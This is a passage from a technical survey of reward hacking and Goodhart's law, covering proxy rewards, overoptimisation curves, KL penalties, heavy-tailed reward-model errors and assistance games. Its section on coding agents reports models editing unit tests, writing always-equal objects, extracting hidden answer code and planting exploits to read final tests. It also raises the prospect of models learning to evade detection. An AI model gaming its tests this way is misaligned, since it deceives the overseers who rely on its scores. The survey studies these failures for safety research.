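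The definition also doesn't depend on the size of a reversal. A proxy that gets one reward wrong by a millionth can be hackable, just like one that rewards a driver for crashing. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that covers every policy, but it doesn't indicate how much damage to expect. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead counts optimising a proxy as hacking only if it leaves true reward lower than under a given base policy.

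### Errors in the agent's world model

An agent with a perfect reward function can still go wrong if it plans with a world model that wrongly predicts the results of the agent's actions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the definition to world models. A world model is exploitable if, for some pair of policies, it predicts a higher return for the policy that has the lower return in reality.

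The shopping-bill argument no longer works, because changing the predictions changes the quantities rather than the prices, and returns are not linear in the predictions. The proof compares slopes instead. For any given world model, the return is a ratio of polynomials in the policy's action probabilities, so at every policy some direction of change raises it fastest. If the directions for the model and for reality differ anywhere in an open set, some small change of policy raises one return and lowers the other. If they agree throughout the open set, they must agree everywhere because the functions are smooth, so the model and reality rank all policies identically. Therefore, on any set of policies that contains an open set, every world model is exploitable unless it is trivial or ranks all policies correctly. The same proof gives Skalse and colleagues' theorem about reward functions as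 a special case.

There is no general guarantee that a finite set of policies has an interesting unexploitable world model. A counterexample has two states and three policies. One policy takes the rewarded action in both states, another takes it in one state, and the third never takes it. The guarantee fails because every world model ranks the policies in that order, but this also means that a bad model can't lead an agent to choose a worse policy from the three.

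The paper also gives a limit within which an imperfect model does no serious harm. Let rewards run from 0 to 1, and let δ be the largest error that the model makes in the probability of any group of next states. Suppose people can tolerate reversals unless the gap between the two policies exceeds ε both in the model and in reality. No larger reversal can occur if the effective horizon is at most

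H = ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

If ε is 1, the most an agent can earn in one step, a model whose probabilities are off by at most one percentage point is safe for a horizon of 11 steps. A horizon of 101 steps requires a model a hundred times more accurate. The bound is tight, since some tasks have a reversal larger than ε as soon as the horizon exceeds H.

### Why the true return can rise and then fall

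Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain geometrically how training can help at first and then do harm. The visit counts of all possible policies fill a flat-sided solid, with deterministic policies at its corners. Each reward function has a direction in this space in which its return rises fastest. Training on the proxy roughly follows the proxy's direction until it reaches a side of the solid, then moves along that side in whichever direction still raises the proxy fastest.

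A flat map can show the effect. Suppose the proxy's direction is due north and the true reward's direction is north-east, 45° away. Training starts in the middle of the map and heads north, so each unit of distance adds 1 to the proxy return and 0.71 to the true return. It then meets a wall that runs from east-south-east to west-north-west. Training can still get further north by following the wall west-north-west, but each unit of distance along it adds 0.38 to the proxy return and subtracts 0.38 from the true return.

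Each new wall turns the path further from the proxy's direction, so the true return becomes more likely to fall as optimisation continues. A fall is less likely if the angle between the proxy and true reward functions is small.

Karwowski and colleagues simulated small tasks, including grids, trees and randomly generated processes, to measure how often optimising a proxy reward eventually reduces the true return. They drew a true reward function at random and made proxies by mixing it with another random one in varying proportions. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true return rose and then fell as optimisation pressure increased. The drops were smaller for agents with shorter horizons.

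That figure counts every drop, however small, and comes from random proxies, not a programmer's attempts to describe a goal. An earlier study by Pan and colleagues used hand-made proxies and, according to Skalse and colleagues, found reward hacking in five of nine settings. Neither number is an estimate of how often reward functions fail in practice, because the researchers chose the tasks and proxies.

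The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop training. Suppose the designers know that the true reward's direction is within an angle θ of the proxy's. Training that moves at an angle φ to the proxy's direction could then be moving at an angle of φ + θ to the true one, so it is sure to raise the true return only while φ + θ is below 90°. Training should therefore stop once the proxy gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the gain from moving straight in the proxy's direction. On the map, where θ is 45°, sin θ is 0.71 and the gain along the wall is only 0.38, so training stops at the wall.

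This rule prevented the drop in all of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the task. It loses reward because it guards against the worst true reward function within the angle θ. If the true direction on the map were north-west, also 45° from the proxy's, each unit of distance along the wall would add 0.92 to the true return, and stopping would forgo that gain.

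Neth's chill optimisation requires people to notice when things get worse. Karwowski and colleagues' rule can work without anyone watching the true return, but the designers need to know in advance how wrong the proxy might be. If they underestimate this error (θ), the agent may do as badly as one that never stops optimising. The rule also requires an estimate of the policy's visit counts, which takes a lot of computation and is noisy in large tasks.

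### Repairing a proxy with people's preferences

A proxy that leads to terrible behaviour may be wrong about only a few actions. If a city rewards self-driving cars for the average speed on a motorway, for example, the cars may block the slip road so that slower traffic can't join. Correcting that one incentive might be enough, and programmers often make such corrections by hand, retraining the agent after each one. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) automate this process in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*.

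Their method keeps the hand-written proxy and learns a correction to add to it. It trains an agent on the current reward function, then shows people pairs of complete runs, one from this agent and one from a reference policy, such as a rough imitation of human drivers, and asks which they prefer. It fits the correction to all the preferences collected so far, then repeats the process. The method assumes that people are more likely to choose the run with the higher true return when the gap between the returns is larger, with a 73% chance at a gap of 1.

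Many different corrections can fit the same set of preferences, so the method favours small and negative ones. Where the proxy ranks a pair of runs as people do, the training objective pushes the correction towards zero on both. Where it ranks them differently, the objective pushes the correction towards zero only on the run that people preferred, so most of the change comes from lowering the reward for the other run. This suits proxies that reward some behaviour too highly, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think covers most known examples of reward hacking. The method gradually relaxes both pressures, so it can also correct proxies that reward some behaviour too little.

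They tested it on motorway traffic, pandemic lockdown policy, insulin doses for diabetes, and a toy world where an agent waters tomatoes. With the number of preferences they allowed, it matched or beat every alternative in all four, including methods that learn a reward function from scratch. It also produced better policies than the reference policy it used for comparison.

But a computer generated all the preferences from the true reward function, with some random error. Apart from that error, the preferences therefore reflected what was good for the patient or the city, and no agent could distort them by making a bad result look good. In the insulin task, the repair corrected the errors that weaker optimisation exposed, but the agent's performance eventually got worse when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained it on the repaired reward function for longer than they had during the repair.

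The theoretical guarantees apply under narrower conditions than the experiments. One bounds the total loss during learning, but it assumes that returns are a linear function of known features and covers a version of the method that explores more widely than the one tested. Another guarantees that once the agent's policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. This assumes error-free preferences based on how far each run falls short of optimal choices, but the experiments used noisy simulated preferences based on returns. The same guarantee also implies that the repaired proxy is unhackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense, but only for the set containing the agent's policy and the reference policy.

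### Coding agents and the tests that score them

For an agent that writes software, the hand-written score is often a set of unit tests, short programs that check whether code gives the expected outputs. Passing them is a proxy for working code. An agent can pass by solving the problem, but also by editing the tests or writing code that detects them.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how often language models do this by giving them coding tasks with no honest way to pass. They adapted the tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained problems, and SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software projects. In the one-off version of each task, they changed one expected output to a wrong answer. In the conflicting version, they added a test that contradicted an existing one. They told the models to follow the written description and leave the tests alone,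 so a model could pass only by breaking its instructions.

None of the tasks could be passed honestly, but OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote an object that compared as equal to anything, or code that changed its answer depending on how many times a test had called it. These rates measure how often models cheat when honest work fails, not how often they cheat on ordinary tasks.

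Small changes in the set-up had large effects on GPT-5:

| Change | Tasks | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Conflicting LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | Conflicting SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| An option to stop and call for a human | Conflicting SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |

The option to stop helped much less with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero for all the models, but they then solved fewer of the original, possible tasks. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and stopped the models from editing them, but not from cheating in other ways. Both measures follow Skalse and colleagues' advice to limit the set of policies available to the agent. Monitoring by other language models was less dependable, catching 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks and 42–65% on SWE-bench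 tasks.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of the final tests.

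The result depends on how METR counts such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these measurements robust. Counting the attempts as failures may underrate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding them leaves no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. Counting them as successes raises the estimate more than twentyfold, and much of that increase reflects skill at defeating the scoring.

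The first two estimates also depend on METR catching the cheating. METR is somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggests that people would notice worse behaviour too. METR would be more worried by a later model that seemed to misbehave much less, since it might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

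## Reward models learned from human judgements

Unit tests can check whether code works, but developers can't write a similar test for whether an apology is tactful or a summary is fair. For tasks like these, they usually ask people to compare outputs, then train a model to predict which output people would prefer. This reward model gives every output a score, which serves as the proxy, so nobody has to write down what makes an apology tactful. But the reward model may be wrong about outputs unlike the ones people compared, and optimising its score tends to produce such outputs.

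### From comparisons to a tuned policy

The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. This is the base policy, which assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. It writes two responses to each of many prompts, and people pick the better one. The developers then fit a reward model r so that the probability of people preferring response y to response z is

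1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))).

Researchers call this rule the Bradley–Terry model. Finally, the developers tune the policy to write responses with high scores.

Errors can enter at every step. People may prefer a response that only looks good. Even if they judge perfectly, they see a tiny fraction of the possible responses, and many scoring rules fit the same comparisons. Tuning then leads the policy to write text the base policy would hardly ever write, so the reward model has to score text unlike its training data.

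Developers therefore usually limit how far tuning can move the policy, measuring the distance by KL divergence, which was also used for the household's loss in the shopping model. Here it is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the tuned policy's responses y, where π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities of y under the tuned and base policies. If the tuned policy always gives one response that the base policy gives once in a thousand tries, the KL divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. RLHF usually maximises the average score minus a constant times the KL divergence, so a larger constant keeps the policy closer to its base.

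Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to optimise. It leaves the base policy alone, draws n responses from it and returns the one with the highest score. If a fraction u of the base policy's responses score below a certain response, best-of-n makes that response n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of this multiplier over the winning responses gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

whatever the reward model is. The divergence is 1.4 for n = 10, 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. If the scores follow a bell curve, the winner's score grows roughly as the square root of twice the divergence, which is why the winner's overestimate in the example of equally good options grew so slowly.

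### Overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as optimisation continues. Having people judge the policy at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They labelled pairs of responses with the gold model and trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of these labels. They could then score any response with both the proxy and the gold model.

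The proxy score went on rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Two simple formulas fit the gold score well. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, they are

d(a − b·d) for best-of-n, and

d(a − b·ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. Roughly, a measures how much optimisation helps at first, and b measures how quickly the benefit runs out. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. The reinforcement learning curve falls more gently, returning to its starting value at about 7.4 times the divergence of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well.

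Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but reward models of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped, but training four times on the same ones didn't.

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started from a higher level, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that stronger optimisers exploit proxies more. However, Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes, and they expected neither policy to be capable of deliberately manipulating the reward model. They warn that their curves may not hold for a policy that can do so.

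The widely used KL penalty worked like early stopping in these experiments, because the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a divergence that is safe for one method may be too large or too small for the other.

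Developers can also collect new comparisons during training and refit the reward model. If each refit restores the original values of a and b, and the distances covered in each stage add up, covering a distance d in k equal stages raises the final gold score by b·d·ln k. Gao and colleagues derived this result from their formula but did not test it. The result cannot hold for very large k, because the score would grow without limit.

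The gold model makes these measurements possible, but they capture only the gap between a small reward model and a large one. The curves do not show whether the gold model's scores differ from human judgements, or whether people themselves misjudge the responses.

### Newer methods and larger data sets

Some newer methods skip the reward model and tune the policy directly on people's comparisons, but the same decline appears. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score, and found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fit the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Tuned policies often write too much, because people tend to prefer longer answers. Correcting for length during training did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

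Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Their theory treats the true scores of responses as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, no method of using the comparisons can improve the average true score by more than

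σ √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Even if every response is relevant, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling set by the data only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. The theory also gives a rule for how much divergence to allow. It should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more.

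They tested the predicted growth with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Each proxy's highest gold score closely followed the square root of ln M. For the smallest proxy, ln M fit almost equally well, but M and √M fit much worse. The pattern held when random noise changed a third of the labels. However, the experiment used an artificial judge, and the optimiser only selected among responses already written, without training a policy.

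In the theory, the true score levels off under optimisation rather than falling. The ideal proxy scores each response by its average true score given the comparisons, which marks down responses whose true score is uncertain, much as Smith and Winkler's Bayesian correction does. The decline in real experiments therefore suggests that trained reward models score unfamiliar responses higher than the evidence justifies.

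### What a ranking leaves open

A toy simulation shows how badly a proxy learned from little data can perform. A person cares about five quantities, each between −1 and 1, and their true utility is a polynomial in all five, multiplied by a factor that makes it zero at the edges. The person ranks 20 randomly chosen states, with small errors. The agent looks for the simplest polynomial that reproduces the ranking, then uses it to score 1,000 new states.

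In about a quarter of 100 runs, the state that the agent scored highest was in the best tenth by true utility, and in about another quarter it was in the worst fifth. Random picks would land in the worst fifth slightly less often, 20% of the time, but with only 100 runs the difference could easily be luck. The result isn't surprising, because the polynomial has 1,024 adjustable coefficients and a ranking of 20 states provides at most 190 comparisons to set them. Real reward models have far more data and start from language models that already encode a lot about what people like, but they also have to score a vastly larger space of possibilities.

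*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this loss of information in general terms. Under its proxy compression hypothesis, an evaluator reduces many qualities, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, to one score. Very different responses, such as a valid proof and a convincing fake, can then receive the same score, and optimisation moves the policy towards whichever is easier to produce. The hypothesis also holds that policies and evaluators adapt to each other during training, often settling on shared blind spots.

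Wang and colleagues sort the resulting failures by what the policy exploits. The policy may exaggerate surface features that people tend to reward, such as length or flattery. It may write plausible reasoning unrelated to how it reached its answer. A more capable policy may learn the weaknesses of the model that judges it, or change the tests and records used to judge it, as some coding agents do. Replacing the human judges with an AI system does not avoid the problem, because the reward model then learns that system's mistakes.

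The hypothesis organises the known cases well, but it is too imprecise to predict how much damage a given reward model will do. Its more specific claims also fit poorly with Gao and colleagues' work. Wang and colleagues expect reward hacking to get worse as models become more capable, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments the larger policy did not overoptimise more. Wang and colleagues also expect repeated training to stabilise blind spots, whereas the formula for refitted reward models implies steady improvement. The formula assumes that every refit works as well as the first, which Wang and colleagues doubt. An experiment that refits a reward model many times against a strong policy would help to settle the matter.

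### Why rare large errors matter

Two reward models with the same average accuracy can differ in how safe they are to optimise, depending on how often each makes very large errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study this in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* by modelling the proxy as true utility plus an independent error and keeping only the options with the highest proxy scores. They introduced the distinction between a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, and a strong form, in which it is harmful.

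Suppose that true utility is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and compare two kinds of error with the same standard deviation, 0.087. In the light-tailed case, the errors follow an exponential distribution, so the chance of an error above x shrinks by the same factor with every fixed increase in x. In the heavy-tailed case, no error is below 0.1, and the chance of one above x is (0.1/x)³. Either way, the correlation between proxy and true utility across all options is 0.96. The average true utility of the options that survive selection is:

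| Share of options kept | Light-tailed errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 in 20 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 1 in 560 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| 1 in 2,700 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| 1 in 89,000 | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| 1 in 1.2 million | 0.91 | 0.52 |

Further selection does no good or harm when errors are light-tailed, but gradually undoes all the gains from earlier selection when they are heavy-tailed. To reach a proxy score of 11, an option needs an error of at least 10 if its true utility is 1, and at least 11 if its true utility is 0. Under the heavy-tailed distribution, an error above 11 is about three quarters as likely as one above 10, so true utility hardly affects which options reach that score. Under the light-tailed distribution, an error above 11 is about 100,000 times less likely than one above 10.

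El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors, based on the overall correlation. They say that if the correlation is 0.99, selecting less than the top 14% may do harm, and that selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule seems too strict. In the example above, keeping about 30% of the options, the fewest the rule would allow, gives an average true utility of 0.84, but keeping 5% gives 0.92. The result also depends on the tail of true utility. If it is heavier than the tail of the error, the highest proxy scores mostly come from excellent options, and strong selection works very well.

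Large errors may become more common when a system changes the people or things it is scored on. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a recommender whose suggestions gradually shift a user's taste. The proxy used to score the recommender is accurate about what the user originally wanted, but underestimates how quickly tastes shift. Its correlation with true satisfaction is 0.8. Among 100,000 versions of the recommender, the highest true score is 56,539, but the version with the highest proxy score has a true score of 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not consider such a simple model compelling evidence about real recommenders.

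### When a KL penalty fails

Limiting a policy's KL divergence from the base policy does not always prevent the damage caused by optimising against a reward model. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence, yet be no more useful than the base policy.

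The policy achieves this by giving a very rare, wildly overrated response slightly more often. Suppose that the chance of the base policy writing a response overrated by more than t points is 1/t³. Such responses are overrated by 1.5t on average. If a tuned policy raises their probability to 10/t, its average score goes up by about 15 for any large t:

| Overrated by more than | Frequency under the tuned policy | Rise in average score | KL divergence | Largest possible rise with bell-curve errors |
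|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 15 | 1.06 | 1.45 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 15 | 0.020 | 0.20 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 15 | 0.0024 | 0.07 |

If errors are independent of true utility, none of these policies is better than the base policy. The last column gives the largest rise in score that the same divergence could produce if the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of one. With such errors, a small divergence guarantees a small rise in score.

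Kwa and colleagues also prove that if true utility has no upper limit, and true utility and the error are independent and light-tailed, then the average true utility of the best policy rises without limit as the KL penalty weakens. The best policy here is the one that best balances score against penalty, and training may not find it. Similarly, in the heavy-tailed case, only some high-scoring policies are useless, and training could lead to others.

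To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model with Starling. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from an ambiguous result for Starling on random tokens. They also searched automatically for token sequences that Starling greatly overrated. The highest-scoring one they found received 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chat model's own texts. The chat model was so unlikely to write this sequence that using it just 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by only about 0.02. Best-of-n sampling stays within that divergence even with more than a million samples.

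These measurements make the catastrophic case unlikely for the two models, but they don't rule it out. No search can cover every possible sequence, and a light-tailed score is only indirect evidence of a light-tailed error. The models are also small and old by 2026 standards. Developers could guarantee light tails by capping the score, but a cap can create a new error when the real stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no more reason to avoid an enormous loss than a large one.

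### Errors that depend on quality

If reward models have light-tailed errors, the reassuring theorem does not explain why Gao and colleagues' gold scores fell. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that errors and true utility are not independent. Selecting for overrated responses may also select for features that people actively dislike, such as endless repetition of a phrase that the reward model scores highly.

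Light tails and an unbiased proxy aren't enough if the proxy's error depends on true utility. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true utility follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one. The reward model scores every response with a utility above 1 or below −1 correctly. For those in between, its error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of two. Very high scores then nearly always come from middling responses, because middling responses that are hugely overrated are far more common than superb ones. Kwa and colleagues put the average utility of the selected responses at 0 in the limit. It actually approaches 1, since a response near the top of the middle range needs a slightly smaller error to reach the same score. Either way, selecting for higher scores won't yield anything better than a fairly good response.

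Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyse two cases of dependence between utility and the proxy's error. If the two jointly follow a bell curve and utility varies more than the error, average utility keeps rising as selection gets stricter, whatever their correlation. They call this case benign because the proxy becomes less informative among the top options but does no harm. In the other case, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where utility is lowest. Strong selection then drives utility to its minimum, so the outcome is worse than a random choice. This happens faster when the tail is lighter, the opposite of what the results for independent errors would suggest.

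*Take Goodhart Seriously* uses this body of theory to argue for limiting how strongly anyone optimises general-purpose AI systems. It calls the strong form of Goodhart's law a "plausible default" for such systems, because human preferences are complex and a proxy's error can grow along many dimensions. It adds that nobody can know in advance when further optimisation becomes harmful, since that would require a mathematical description of the true goal.

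The claim about the default is weaker than it sounds. *Take Goodhart Seriously* acknowledges that its theorems cover particular families of distributions, and it does not measure the tails in any real system. The number of ways a proxy can be wrong does not determine how heavy the tail is, because many small independent errors tend to add up to a bell curve. Harm from further optimisation also need not be disastrous. In the heavy-tailed example above, utility falls from 0.92 to 0.50, which is what a random choice would have given. Outcomes would be far worse than that only if the largest errors were concentrated on terrible options. That may well be true of a powerful agent that can deceive its judges, but showing it requires an argument beyond the tail theorems.

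The argument that developers don't know when to stop optimising is stronger. Gao and colleagues could predict where the gold score would peak only because they had a gold model to measure it with. A developer who relies on human judgements has to use something like Neth's chill optimisation, which finds the peak only after the policy has passed it.

### Ensembles and correlated proxies

Scoring each response with several reward models, called an ensemble, might make it harder for an optimiser to exploit the mistakes of any one model. The scores can be combined by taking the average, for instance, or, more cautiously, the lowest. If one model out of five gives a nonsensical response 100 points and the others give it none, the average is 20 and the lowest score is 0.

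Combining reward models helps only as far as they make different mistakes. Suppose that true utility and each model's error follow bell curves of equal width. With one model, half of a high score reflects true utility on average. Averaging five models with independent errors raises that share to 83%. If the models share half of their error variance, averaging five raises it only to 63%, and adding more models can't raise it above 67%. Models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share many errors, such as overrating long answers, and taking the lowest score doesn't help when every score is too high.

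The published results seem consistent with this. Aouad and colleagues cite experiments by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues as evidence that ensembles can reduce overoptimisation. The title of Eisenstein and colleagues' paper states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

*Correlated Proxies*, the paper that counts optimisation as hacking only if it leaves people worse off than the base policy would, takes a different approach. It asks what a developer can guarantee knowing only that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation r under the base policy. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under that policy. The proxy is then r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an unrelated remainder. The χ² divergence (chi-squared) is another measure of how far a policy has moved, the sum of (π − π₀)²/π₀. No policy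 can raise the average of the remainder by more than the square root of χ², so

true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)] / r.

This bound does not assume independence, and it holds even for heavy-tailed rewards with finite variance. It also suggests penalising χ² instead of KL divergence. For the four policies in the table of overrated responses, KL divergence falls from 1.06 to 0.0024 as the errors get more extreme, while χ² rises from about 10,000 to about 10 million. A penalty on χ² would therefore rule out the policies that a KL penalty allows.

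For agents that act over many steps, *Correlated Proxies* also recommends comparing how often the policies visit each state, because small changes in action probabilities can add up to a large change in where the agent ends up. Kwa and colleagues point out that this doesn't solve their problem by itself, since KL divergence between visit frequencies has the same weakness.

The guarantee can disappear even when optimisation would help, as best-of-n sampling shows. Its χ² divergence is n²/(2n − 1) − 1, or about n/2, which grows much faster than its KL divergence. Suppose that the correlation r is 0.9 and proxy scores follow a bell curve. For n = 10, the proxy gain is 1.54 standard deviations, and the bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.71. For n = 100, the proxy gain is 2.51, but the bound guarantees nothing. If the errors are harmless and also follow a bell curve, choosing the best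 of 100 would bring a true gain of about 2.3. A developer who accepts only guaranteed improvements has to give up most of that gain, and must still trust that the correlation measured under the base policy reflects what people value and not just what they say in comparisons.

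## Agents that are uncertain what people want

Most of the agents discussed so far take a reward function or reward model as the definition of their goal. If it is wrong, nothing in that goal directs the agent towards what its designers meant. Stuart Russell and other researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have instead proposed agents that aim to satisfy people's preferences but start out uncertain what those are. Such an agent treats everything people do, including writing a reward function or reaching for an off switch, as evidence about their preferences.

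### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this arrangement as a game between a human and a robot, which researchers now often call an assistance game. The reward function contains a parameter θ that represents what the human wants. At the start, θ is drawn at random from a prior, a probability distribution that both players know, but only the human sees the result. The two then act in a shared environment, and both receive the reward given by the true θ. The robot therefore gains by learning what the human wants, and the human gains by teaching it.

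An older method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward function by watching a person act. It assumes the person is just trying to do the task well, but a person who is teaching well can act differently. In an example from the same paper, a person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and is in fact 0.52. Someone thinking only about the first two items would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, instead of one of each, worth 1. The robot would conclude that θ is above 0.5, and probably well above, so it would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each instead, the first two items are worth 0.04 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

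The right way to interpret a person's action thus depends on what they would have done if they had different preferences. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes this point about assistance games in general, where the robot's beliefs should depend on the human's entire policy as well as the observed action.

Earlier researchers had explored only small assistance games, with about ten or fewer possible values of θ. *AssistanceZero* (2025) extends the approach to an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for a version in which the human's goal can change from round to round. This work makes the proposal more practical but leaves open whether any reward function in the model captures what people want.

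### Reading a reward function as evidence

Designers can keep writing reward functions under this proposal, but the agent interprets them differently. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that designers choose a proxy because it produces good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. In their model,

P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × T),

where T is the average true return of an agent that optimises the proxy in the training environment, and β is how good the designer is at choosing proxies. Bayes' rule then converts this into a probability for each possible true reward function.

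Suppose a designer can tell a delivery robot either to avoid grass or to ignore it. On the training map, avoiding grass gives a true return of 3. Ignoring it shortens the route but damages the grass, so the true return is 1 if the grass matters and 4 if it doesn't. With β equal to 1, a designer who cares about grass tells the robot to avoid it with probability e³/(e³ + e¹), or 88%. A designer who doesn't care gives the same instruction with probability e³/(e³ + e⁴), or 27%. If the robot initially assigns equal probability to the two kinds of designer, it should assign a 77% probability to grass mattering after it receives the instruction.

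Suppose the map contains no lava. A designer who wants the robot to avoid lava and one who doesn't mind it are equally likely to write any given reward function. So the robot should learn nothing about lava from the function, even if the function gives lava a score of zero.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues tested the idea in Lavaland, a simulated grid where a robot has to reach a target. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, but 5% of each test map was lava. In one version, two sensors gave matching readings for every square in training, but at test time one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. In the hardest versions, the robot received only 50 numbers for each square, with no label for lava. Robots that used inverse reward design and planned cautiously entered the lava less often than robots that treated the proxy as the true reward. All the methods did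 worse when the designer defined the proxy on the output of a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

### Why correct beliefs prevent the optimiser's curse

An agent with correct beliefs is not systematically disappointed by its choices. Let D be all its evidence, and let m(x) be the average true utility of option x given D. The agent chooses the option x* with the highest m. Its choice depends only on D, so the average true utility of x* given D is m(x*). On average, the chosen option is therefore worth what the agent expected, however many options it compared.

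This assumes that the agent is right about both the spread of true utilities and the errors in its evidence. Suppose that true utilities and errors follow bell curves with a standard deviation of one, but the agent thinks that the errors spread only a third as widely. It then credits each option with nine tenths of its raw score, when the right share is half:

| Number of options | Winner's average raw score | Utility the agent expects | Average true utility |
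|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.96 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 4.12 | 2.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.89 | 6.20 | 3.44 |

The agent still chooses the best available option here because its mistake inflates all the estimates in the same proportion. It would lose true utility if it overrated some options more than others. The proxy has moved from the reward function into the prior and the model of how people's actions reveal their preferences, and an optimiser can exploit errors in either.

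An agent can't choose better plans merely by knowing that its proxy is flawed. Suppose that a proxy scores one plan 10 and another 9, and the agent learns that each score may be 5 too high or 5 too low, with equal probability. The average for each plan stays the same, so the agent should still choose the first. To do better, it needs information about the errors, such as that the proxy tends to overrate unfamiliar plans, and that information can be wrong too.

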